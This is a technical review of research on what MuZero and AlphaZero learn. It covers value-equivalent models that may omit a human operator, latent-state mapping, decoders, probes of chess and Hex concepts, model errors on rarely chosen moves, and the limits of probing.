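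The policy term that the proof leaves out also limits what the model can ignore. Two chess positions may be equally good for White but require different moves. A model trained only to predict values could treat them as the same, but one that must also predict the search's move probabilities has to distinguish them. Grimm and colleagues (2020) list the components of MuZero's policy among the functions for which its model has to be right. They suggest that this variety of functions and policies may explain why MuZero performed better than earlier algorithms based on the same principle.

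### Averages in place of outcomes

Even when a variable affects the reward, the model may need to represent only its average effect. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies this for MuZero's loss and related losses. It proves that, for a continuous state space and a given value function, a deterministic latent model can predict the expected value one step ahead even if the environment is random.

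Suppose the operator stays with probability 0.7, and the next state is worth 1 if the operator is present and 0 otherwise. A deterministic model can move to a single latent state with a value of 0.7, which may correspond to neither real outcome. The value prediction is exactly right, although the model does not represent two possible futures.

A random model would seem better suited to this situation, but Voelcker and colleagues found that MuZero's kind of loss trains such models badly. The loss compares a value sampled from the model with a value sampled from the environment, so it penalises randomness in the model as well as error. In the example, the expected squared errors are as follows:

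| Model's prediction | Mean predicted value | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stays with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Operator always stays | 1 | 0.30 |
| One latent state with value 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Training would favour the second model over the first, although the second is wrong about both the operator and the average value. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss with this fault *uncalibrated*. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic, so it can learn the third solution.

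The correction estimates the variance that the model's own randomness adds and subtracts it from the loss. In small random environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. It also clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid bodies. It made less difference on simulated dogs, but random models did better there than deterministic ones, even though the simulator has no randomness. A deterministic model may therefore not be the easiest to train, even if it is sufficient in theory.

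### Permitted and forced omission

None of these results implies that a trained MuZero network has dropped the information it is allowed to drop, because the true model always satisfies the training objective too. If the reward doesn't depend on the operator, one network could track the operator's movements perfectly and another not at all, yet both could have the same loss and play identically.

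*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cites MuZero and EfficientZero as evidence that a model can succeed at control while discarding the details of its observations. Success at control shows that these details were unnecessary for the task, but researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it discarded them. EfficientZero is also a less clear example than MuZero, because its extra loss for consistent latent states encourages it to keep more detail.

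Omission becomes useful when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues tested this in 2020 by restricting the capacity of models for the four-room grid, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They compared training for value equivalence with maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model to observed transitions. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially under the tightest restrictions. A small model that represents the operator has less capacity left for the machine, so dropping the operator can lower its loss, but a network with spare capacity benefits little from this.

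What a model may omit also depends on the environment. In the machine example, changing the reward reduced the free dimensions from 16 to none, while the learning algorithm stayed the same. An effect of w on the machine would matter in the same way, because the value of a state would then depend on whether the operator was there. So knowing that an agent uses MuZero's algorithm is not enough to tell whether its model can ignore people. We also need to know whether people affect the agent's rewards, directly or indirectly.

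If the agent could not observe w, and its other observations contained no information about the operator, the model could learn only the operator's average effect, however large that effect was.

### Do networks encode more than they need?

Neural networks often represent information that their training didn't obviously require, so what an objective allows an agent to ignore may tell us little about what real agents ignore. Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from Letcher and colleagues, who studied agents that learn action values for several goals without being given a model of the environment, and asked what model those values imply.

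*P-learning* holds an agent's values fixed and uses the Bellman equation to adjust a candidate model until it is consistent with them. This reverses ordinary value learning, which adjusts the values to fit a fixed environment.

In Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, the researchers trained an agent on only four goals, all of them positions. The model extracted from this agent was accurate even for variables that the rewards never directly depended on. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching particular angular velocities, which were never goals for the original agent. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, agents trained on velocities and agents trained on positions had nearly the same implicit model.

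These agents learned about the arm's speed because it affects where the arm will be a moment later, so they needed it to predict the value of reaching a position. Like an operator who affects the machine, speed is something the agent cannot ignore without increasing the loss. The experiment is good evidence that a simple reward can require a rich model, but much weaker evidence that agents learn about things that have no effect on the reward.

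In their analysis of P-learning, Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is usually enough to identify the true transitions in a finite deterministic environment, because a typical reward function gives every state a different value. In the first version of the machine example, however, two states that differ only in w have the same value for every goal that ignores w, so adding more such goals cannot distinguish them. Basic P-learning would return the correct probabilities for x, but its predictions about w would depend on the researcher's initial guess.

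A broader range of goals does remove the freedom. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals in a finite environment that they fully observe. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent. They proved that the agent's choices determine every transition probability P to within

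√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, an optimal agent with sequences of up to 51 subgoals has an error of at most 0.1. If δ is 0.5, the limit rises only to 0.14. The result doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act randomly. The models extracted from random agents are less accurate.

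An agent with this range of goals could not ignore w, since its possible goals include reaching a state where the operator is absent. But a chess program's only goal is to win, so the theorem does not apply to it. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need not model the transitions.

Unnecessary information can also survive in a simpler way. If w is in MuZero's input, the representation function may pass it into the latent state s⁰ just because nothing in training removes it, and a probe could then detect the operator there. The information is less likely to persist through the imagined steps that follow, because the dynamics function would have to learn how w changes, and learning this would not improve any prediction.

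## What has been found inside trained MuZero models

Many different models can satisfy MuZero's training objective, so researchers have to examine an agent's trained network to find out what it has learned. Since 2020, they have mapped the latent states, trained a second network to turn those states back into boards and screens, compared the model's predictions with the real game, and changed the search to measure how well the agent still played. Most of the networks they studied are far smaller than the ones DeepMind trained for chess and Go, so the results may not fully apply to those larger networks.

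### A map of the latent space

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, the task of driving a car up a hill. They chose it because the car's position and velocity describe the whole environment, which makes the agents' latent states simple enough to draw. They projected these states, of four or eight numbers each, onto three dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

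Before training, almost all situations had nearly the same latent state. By the end, the latent states formed a curved sheet on which the grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable, with some parts stretched and others compressed. MuZero's training targets did not include position or velocity, but the agent received both as input and needed them to predict when it would reach the goal, so it is not very surprising that the network kept them.

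The stretching reflected how the car moves. Two cars can have nearly the same position and speed, yet one reaches the goal while the other just misses it, rolls back and needs another run. The network placed such states far apart and grouped states that the car can quickly move between, which also had similar values. Because MountainCar has only one goal, grouping states by travel time is nearly the same as grouping them by value, so the experiment can't show which of the two the training favours.

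De Vries and colleagues then took a successful run and computed its latent states in two ways. In one, the representation function h encoded every real observation. In the other, h encoded only the first observation, and the dynamics function g computed all the later latent states from the actions. The two sets of latent states described the same run but lay in different regions of the latent space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. MuZero's loss allows this because it has no term that compares the two sets.

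The agent can still choose well from a latent state that has drifted. The researchers tested this by giving agents a real observation only once every x steps, so the agents had to rely on unrolled latent states in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar at x = 10, although they had been trained with the model unrolled for only three steps. At larger values of x, performance declined for every variant except one, which still solved the task at x = 200, the length of an entire run. That variant had an extra loss that pulled each unrolled latent state towards the encoding of the real observation. The test used a single repetition of each variant, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain.

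### Reading boards and screens from latent states

Larger games have far too many states for a map of this kind. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised 2025), Guei, Ju and colleagues instead trained a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained one MuZero model with a decoder for each of five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For the Atari games, they also used a loss that pulled unrolled latent states towards encoded ones.

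For comparison, they trained a version of each model without the decoder:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the version without a decoder, whose rating the researchers fixed at 1,000. A lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 62% of games. This is not clear evidence that the decoder helps, because when the researchers varied the weights of the two extra losses, the Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had also trained MuZero to predict observations. This made the model slightly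 more accurate, but the agent's behavior changed little.

For positions from late in training, the decoder reproduced the stones in Go accurately. In Gomoku it added a few blurred stones in the wrong places, perhaps because the 15 × 15 board is harder to encode. In the Atari games it got most outlines right but blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and left out the ball in Breakout.

The latent state may still have contained information about the ball, even though the decoded image left it out. The agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, which would be hard to do without some information about where the ball was going. The ball covers only a few of the screen's 9,216 pixels, so a decoder can omit it with very little effect on its loss. A decoder's failure to reconstruct something is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks information about it.

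The decoder's success is also hard to interpret because Guei and colleagues trained it together with the rest of the network. Its loss pushed the latent state to retain the picture, including parts that plain MuZero might have dropped. The clear Go boards show that a latent state can hold the whole position without visibly weakening play, but MuZero might not retain it when trained without the decoder.

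A probe avoids this problem if the researcher fits it after training and leaves the network unchanged. Haile (2026) did this in *SkyNet* for Skyjo, a card game in which each player has a grid of twelve cards, most face-down at first, and the lowest total wins. Haile trained a plain MuZero agent as a baseline and fitted linear probes to latent states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. Haile scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

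Probes of the plain MuZero agent predicted the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an R² of 0.48, so the agent retained information about what was on the table without a decoder. R² was negative for the sums of the player's own and the opponent's face-down cards. For a second agent, which Haile also trained to predict the winner and the final ranking, the corresponding values were 0.08 and 0.17. Haile concludes that the plain agent discards the hidden information entirely.

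This conclusion is doubtful. The average card in the Skyjo deck is worth about 5.1, so ten face-down cards add up to about 51 on average, and two to about 10. A probe that reads the number of face-down cards should therefore predict their sum much better than a constant guess does. The negative scores may mean that the probes fit accidental patterns, since successive decisions in a game share many hidden cards. The results for visible features are more reliable.

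Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the agent's decisions. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, by Zhang (2026), tested for such effects in two other systems, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to simulate Atari games. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores in Breakout and Pong. When Zhang shifted the internal states along the directions the probes had found, the systems' predictions changed accordingly. The decoder and MountainCar studies read MuZero's latent states without altering them, so they are evidence that the model carries information about the board or the car, but weaker evidence that the search uses it.

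### Imagined positions

Information in the first latent state may be lost as the model predicts further ahead. Guei and colleagues examined pictures decoded after 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. In Go and Gomoku, the boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner. The paddle, the ghosts and the ball faded or moved to the wrong places, and the score became unreadable.

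The researchers also unrolled the models from the first move to the end of the game. In a projection of the decoded pictures, the imagined board games followed the course of the real ones despite several mistakes, but the imagined Atari games did not. The Atari games stayed close to the real ones only when the researchers restarted the unroll from a real observation five steps earlier, the same number of steps the models are unrolled in training.

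The models did worse on unfamiliar play. Their errors were generally larger in 500 games from the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly, than in 500 games from the end. The final network had long since stopped training on play like that in the early games. In some games the errors levelled off, for example after about 100 steps in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

MuZero's search also includes illegal moves and moves after the end of a game. In a search tree from Gomoku, the decoder produced sharp boards for legal positions, but blurred ones when a stone was placed on an occupied point or a move was made after one player had won. Guei and colleagues take this as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with such positions. The decoder had no examples of them either, so the blur could come from the decoder as well as from the latent state.

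The value predictions in that tree were more reliable than the pictures. In one branch, Black completed five in a row, and the search continued with imagined moves until White had five in a row too. The network still predicted a win for Black. A network that only detected lines of five would have found one for each side, so the latent state seems to have preserved the result of the game, at least in this branch.

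To check how long this lasts, the researchers took 500 games and continued each for 100 imagined moves past its end. The predicted values stayed close to the real result for about ten moves, then became less accurate. This early accuracy is probably partly because Schrittwieser and colleagues designed the training to treat finished games as absorbing states. With an unroll of five steps, this training reaches at most about five moves past the end, so the accuracy beyond that point is generalisation.

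This accuracy matters most to the search near the end of a game. As legal moves run out, a growing share of the positions in the tree are past the end of the game, and the share is larger in bigger trees, such as those with 1,600 simulations. Arbitrary values at those positions would distort the search's averages.

### Errors about moves the agent seldom makes

Jinke He and colleagues tested how close MuZero's models come to being value equivalent. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft by firing its engines (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play Breakout, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout.

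Their measure compares the rewards that a fixed sequence of actions earns in the real environment with the rewards that the model predicts for it. For a sequence of h actions, the error is

| Σ_{k=0..h−1} γᵏ r_k − Σ_{k=0..h−1} γᵏ r̂_k |

where r_k is the real reward at step k and r̂_k is the predicted one. The network's value estimates play no part, so the error comes from the model alone.

The first test was on the agents' own behaviour, using sequences no longer than the unrolls in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

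They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less random.

Cart Pole shows how such errors can arise. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. Once the agent balances the pole well, almost every step in its recent games has a reward of 1, so a model that always predicted 1 would be almost exactly right about those games. But if repeated pushes in one direction made the pole fall after six steps, the same model would still predict a total reward of about 8 over eight steps, which is about 2 too high.

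Lack of experience explains these errors better than a fault in the loss does. Voelcker and colleagues showed that MuZero's loss is uncalibrated for stochastic models, but they also proved that it is sound for a deterministic model in a deterministic environment. MuZero's model is deterministic, and so were all three environments, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly on data covering every action would have made none of these errors.

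The errors matter because an agent improves by finding plans better than its current ones. Jinke He and colleagues used models from each stage of training to evaluate the agent's policies from every stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies the agent learned later, so searching deeper in those models would not have revealed how good these policies were. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for policies to earn different rewards, but it grew when the researchers extended the sequences to 50 steps.

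The next test replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for every action, and the network's value estimates with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, search with the learned model still found some good moves, but far fewer than the same search with the real environment as its model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. This test is harsher than MuZero's normal search because the random play ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, far beyond anything in training.

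With the prior restored, search with the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search with the real environment did. In Breakout, it did not outperform the prior. In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the paths that the search explored were smaller when the prior guided it. The prior imitates the agent's behaviour, which also supplies the training data, so the model is most accurate for the actions that the prior favours.

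The policy prior mainly saves computation in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also protects the search from errors in the model. This protection makes the agent more conservative, because the search rarely visits a good plan that is far from the agent's usual play, and the model's predictions about such a plan are unreliable.

The value estimates are also unreliable for positions the agent rarely reaches. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent has five actions, so a search with a budget of five just compares the estimated values after each of them. This did much worse than following the prior without any search. With a perfect simulator, the errors could only come from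 the value function.

Even within its own game, then, a MuZero model is reliable only a few steps ahead and along lines of play similar to the agent's own. Outside those limits, its predictions may be wrong about the rewards as well as the details.

### Why the agents still play well

An agent that plays well is mostly in states where its model is accurate, and it starts a new search from a real observation at every move. Errors can also cancel out, because MuZero's search relies on averages of value estimates. For example, four estimates with errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 have an average error of zero.

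Guei and colleagues measured this by averaging the values of 15 or 30 successive latent states. In the board games, search trees reach about these depths with 400 and over 10,000 simulations, respectively. In Go, the averages were much more accurate than single values from the unrolled model, because values that were too high offset others that were too low. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to have the same sign, but they stayed within bounds. A bias that is equal for all moves doesn't affect which move looks best.

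They also argue mathematically that the search will still converge on the best move if the average error for each move shrinks to zero. Their argument uses a simpler search rule than MuZero's and assumes, based on these measurements, that the errors do shrink. There is reason to expect that some will not, because the search visits moves with high values more often, including moves whose values are too high by mistake, so the errors it collects are not a random sample.

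The effect of larger searches depends on the game. With more than 400 simulations per move, the Go and Gomoku agents kept improving and the Pong agent stayed near the maximum score, but the Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues had seen a similar decline with fewer simulations. Outside Go, their agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations than with their normal budgets of 10 to 50.

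The larger benefit of planning comes during training. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by switching off parts of MuZero's search in eight tasks: Go, Sokoban, three games in the style of Pac-Man or other Atari games, and three simulated bodies to control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero 100%:

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (the agent looks only one step ahead, to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
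| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Training targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| All of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helps training by giving the policy network better targets and by leading the agent into better play, which produces more useful data. After training, the policy network alone retains most of the skill. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

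The search that produces these gains can be shallow. When the researchers limited the tree to two steps during training, the policy network still became nearly as good as without the limit in most tasks, and reasonably good in Sokoban and Go. So a model that is accurate for only a few steps is enough for much of what MuZero learns. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent its policy and values, and less by supporting lookahead. This may be true of Breakout, but it does not fit Go, where MuZero becomes much stronger when it searches for longer.

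Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply after that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. Even a perfect model could not make up for a policy prior and value function learned on other mazes.

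## What probes of AlphaZero's chess network found

DeepMind researchers have studied the full-size AlphaZero chess network. Unlike MuZero's network, it doesn't have to predict future positions, but it learns from the same targets MuZero uses in board games, so it is a good test of what knowledge training on those targets can produce.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether the network, which had never seen a human game, had learned the concepts that human players use.

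### How the probes worked

In this study, a concept is a rule that assigns a number to a chess position. "Has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Mobility is a score based on how many squares the pieces attack.

The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions with formulas its programmers wrote. These cover 13 basic concepts, such as material, king safety, threats and the total evaluation, with separate versions for each side and for different phases of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts, covering forks, pins, open files, pawn structure and similar features.

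The positions came from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, a database of human games, with duplicate positions removed. Each numerical concept had 100,000 positions for fitting the probe and another 30,000 for testing it. Yes-or-no concepts had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left at least 50,363 positions for fitting.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next. For every concept, every block and many saved copies of the network from different points in training, the researchers fitted a separate linear probe:

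g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the result into a probability. The fitting minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. Such a *sparse* probe is deliberately weak, because a more powerful one could learn to compute the concept from the activations, and its success would be poor evidence that the network represents the concept.

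McGrath and colleagues scored the numerical probes by R², as Haile did for Skyjo. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

The researchers also fitted the same probes to the raw input and to the untrained network. These comparisons are necessary because the input already determines nearly all of the concepts. The network can't add information about them, but it can convert the information into a form that a linear probe can read. For example, whether a player can capture the enemy queen depends on combinations of pieces and empty squares, which a weighted sum over single squares cannot express. If a probe succeeds after ten blocks and fails on the input, the network has done part of the calculation. As a further control, they fitted probes to random numbers, and these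 scored zero everywhere.

### What the probes could read

The results varied a great deal between concepts:

| Concept | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Material of one side | 1 point per pawn, 3 per knight or bishop, 5 per rook, 9 per queen | Easy to predict from the raw input and from every block, even before training |
| Material difference | One side's points minus the other's | Predictable only after training, and better in later blocks |
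| Threats (Stockfish) | Attacks on pieces, weighted by importance | In trained networks, best in an early block, then much worse |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if given the turn | Improves throughout the network |
| Total evaluation (Stockfish) | All of Stockfish's concepts combined | R² above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards |

An R² of 0.75 is high for a concept as complex as the total evaluation. Probes for the same concept scored very low early in the network's training.

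Mobility and king safety are more complex than material but less complex than the total evaluation. McGrath and colleagues plot the scores for these two concepts but don't give the numbers. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a later DeepMind study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), gives a rough figure for Stockfish's concepts as a group. They looked for directions in the activations that rank positions with a concept above positions without it. In the last layer that the policy and value outputs share, the ranking was right for 76% of test comparisons for Stockfish's concepts and for 99% for the presence of particular pieces. A random direction would be right about half the time.

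McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for the total evaluation was furthest from Stockfish's score. The probe rated 12 of them as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account.

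The mate-threat result also suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. Of the concepts in the study, mate threat comes closest to representing another agent. However, it concerns only where the opponent's pieces can go, and the researchers did not probe for the opponent's skill or intentions.

The probes failed on some concepts. Several involving pawns scored low everywhere, and a few concepts stayed close to zero. The probes may be at fault, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe may not be able to use enough activations to track them.

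### When the concepts appeared

Many of the scores began to rise about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. At about the same time, between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network went from treating all first moves as roughly equal to favouring standard ones.

To relate the concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's value estimate from the concept scores:

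v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The list c contains the concept scores for a position, and the tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of the value output. The researchers refitted the weights w for each saved copy of the network. When c contained only the differences between the two players' counts of each type of piece, the weights had settled close to the conventional piece values by 128,000 training steps.

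They then used six broader Stockfish concepts to predict the value estimate. Material began to predict it at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. Space, which measures control of the centre, came later and had a fairly low weight. Imbalance, a score for combinations of pieces, made almost no difference. The formula uses only concept scores and the final output, so it shows that the two vary together, but not how the network calculates the output.

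Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions by studying the network's games before he saw the other results. He reviewed 100 games from each of three matches between copies of the network at successive stages of training. He judged that the network had a crude understanding of material after 16,000 training steps and a solid one after 32,000. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that by 128,000 steps the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

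The researchers repeated the probing on a second training run, which started from different random weights, and the concepts developed in much the same way. Preferences between good moves were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies of similar quality. Of four training runs, two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two strongly favoured the other. This suggests the concepts depend mainly on the game and the training method, while the choice between similarly good moves depends partly on chance.

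### Probes and behaviour in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play to find out whether AlphaZero uses such concepts when it plays. They studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board.

The researchers tested nine patterns that human players know. The simplest is the *bridge*, two pieces separated by a pair of empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe.

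They generated 2,500 boards to probe for each concept. Boards without the concept had the same pieces in random places. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way. This keeps all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex, so they counted only the accuracy a probe gained over its control.

The tests of play used 100 boards per concept. On each board, the agent wins if it uses the pattern correctly and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, and probes could detect them in its network.

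The agent's play began to improve before the probe scores did. The search found the right moves while the policy network still gave higher probability to others, and the network learned the patterns later, as it was trained to match the search. MuZero's training has the same loop, but its search depends on a learned model, so it can find a pattern this way only if the model predicts the relevant moves well enough.

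The agent was weakest on *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Human players learn to leave them empty because filling one wastes a move. The probes detected dead cells less well than other concepts, and at the end of training the agent still filled them in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the result stays the same, which fits a training objective that rewards only the result.

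Probes and tests together are better evidence than probes alone that the agent uses what its network represents, but they are still indirect evidence. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on the same boards where its network fails to represent it, and they did not alter the representations to see whether the agent's moves changed.

### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

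Probes for known concepts cannot find knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues tried to find such knowledge by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, or less of it, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. For the first case, they looked for a sparse vector v such that

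v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t,

where z⁺_t are the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻_t are those at the same step of a rejected line. For the second case, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.

This produced many candidate vectors, and two filters removed most of them. The first kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to an earlier copy of itself. The copy initially chose AlphaZero's preferred move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. It then trained on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

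The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the last shared layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, although the raw inputs of the two sets were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than directions from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter is rough because a concept could be familiar to human players and still be rare in their games.

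Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

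| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four did better, though one improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the gain could be due to easier puzzles in the final round or growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style. The preprint says that the grandmasters "show improvements". The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

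The new concepts are hard to name, but they are clearly about chess. One combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

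Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero's objective and training explain some of its unusual choices. Its training doesn't encourage quick wins, so it sometimes chooses a slow plan where a human would simplify. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself, so it looks for the best move against an equally strong player, whereas a human may set traps for an opponent who is likely to make mistakes.

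The researchers also tested whether AlphaZero uses the concepts its activations contain. They moved the activations slightly towards a concept's vector and checked whether the policy network then solved more puzzles on that theme. It did, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had fitted their concepts best. Because this test changes the activations themselves, it provides stronger evidence of use than a probe provides. But they ran it on strategic themes that people had already labelled, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the newly discovered concepts in the same way.

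### What probes cannot rule out

None of these studies probed for information about AlphaZero's operators, training or shutdown. McGrath and colleagues chose all their concepts in advance, and all of them concern chess. A program can calculate the labels for nearly all of these concepts from the position. The exceptions are a few concepts about whether a piece was captured on a given square on the next move, which the researchers labelled from game records. Labels can therefore use information from outside the position, but only if someone has recorded it.

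The label must also vary between positions. R² compares the probe's errors with the variation in the label:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true label, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average label. If the label is the same for every position, the denominator is zero and R² is undefined. AlphaZero's operators had no part in the human games in ChessBase, and whatever was true of them when the researchers ran the network was true for every position, so a probe for the operators on this data would have no variation to predict.

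Researchers could create a label that varies, but the result might be misleading. In McGrath and colleagues' training runs, for example, AlphaZero played 20% of its games to the end and resigned the others once its expected score fell to 5% or less. If a researcher labeled positions from these games by whether the resignation rule was in force, a probe could do better than chance just by detecting hopeless positions, which occur mostly in games without the rule. The network would not need to represent the rule itself.

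Even with a good label, a low score does not prove that the information is missing. For example, an unrestricted linear probe could calculate the material difference, one side's points minus the other's, exactly from the raw input. The sparse probe failed there because it could use only a small part of the input. The score for threats falls in the later blocks of the trained network, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

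A high probe score does not prove that the network uses a concept, because the probe might be reading a different feature that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation between concepts and activations, not causation. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, repeats this caveat. Changing the activations would be a better test, but it could push the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output may be meaningless.

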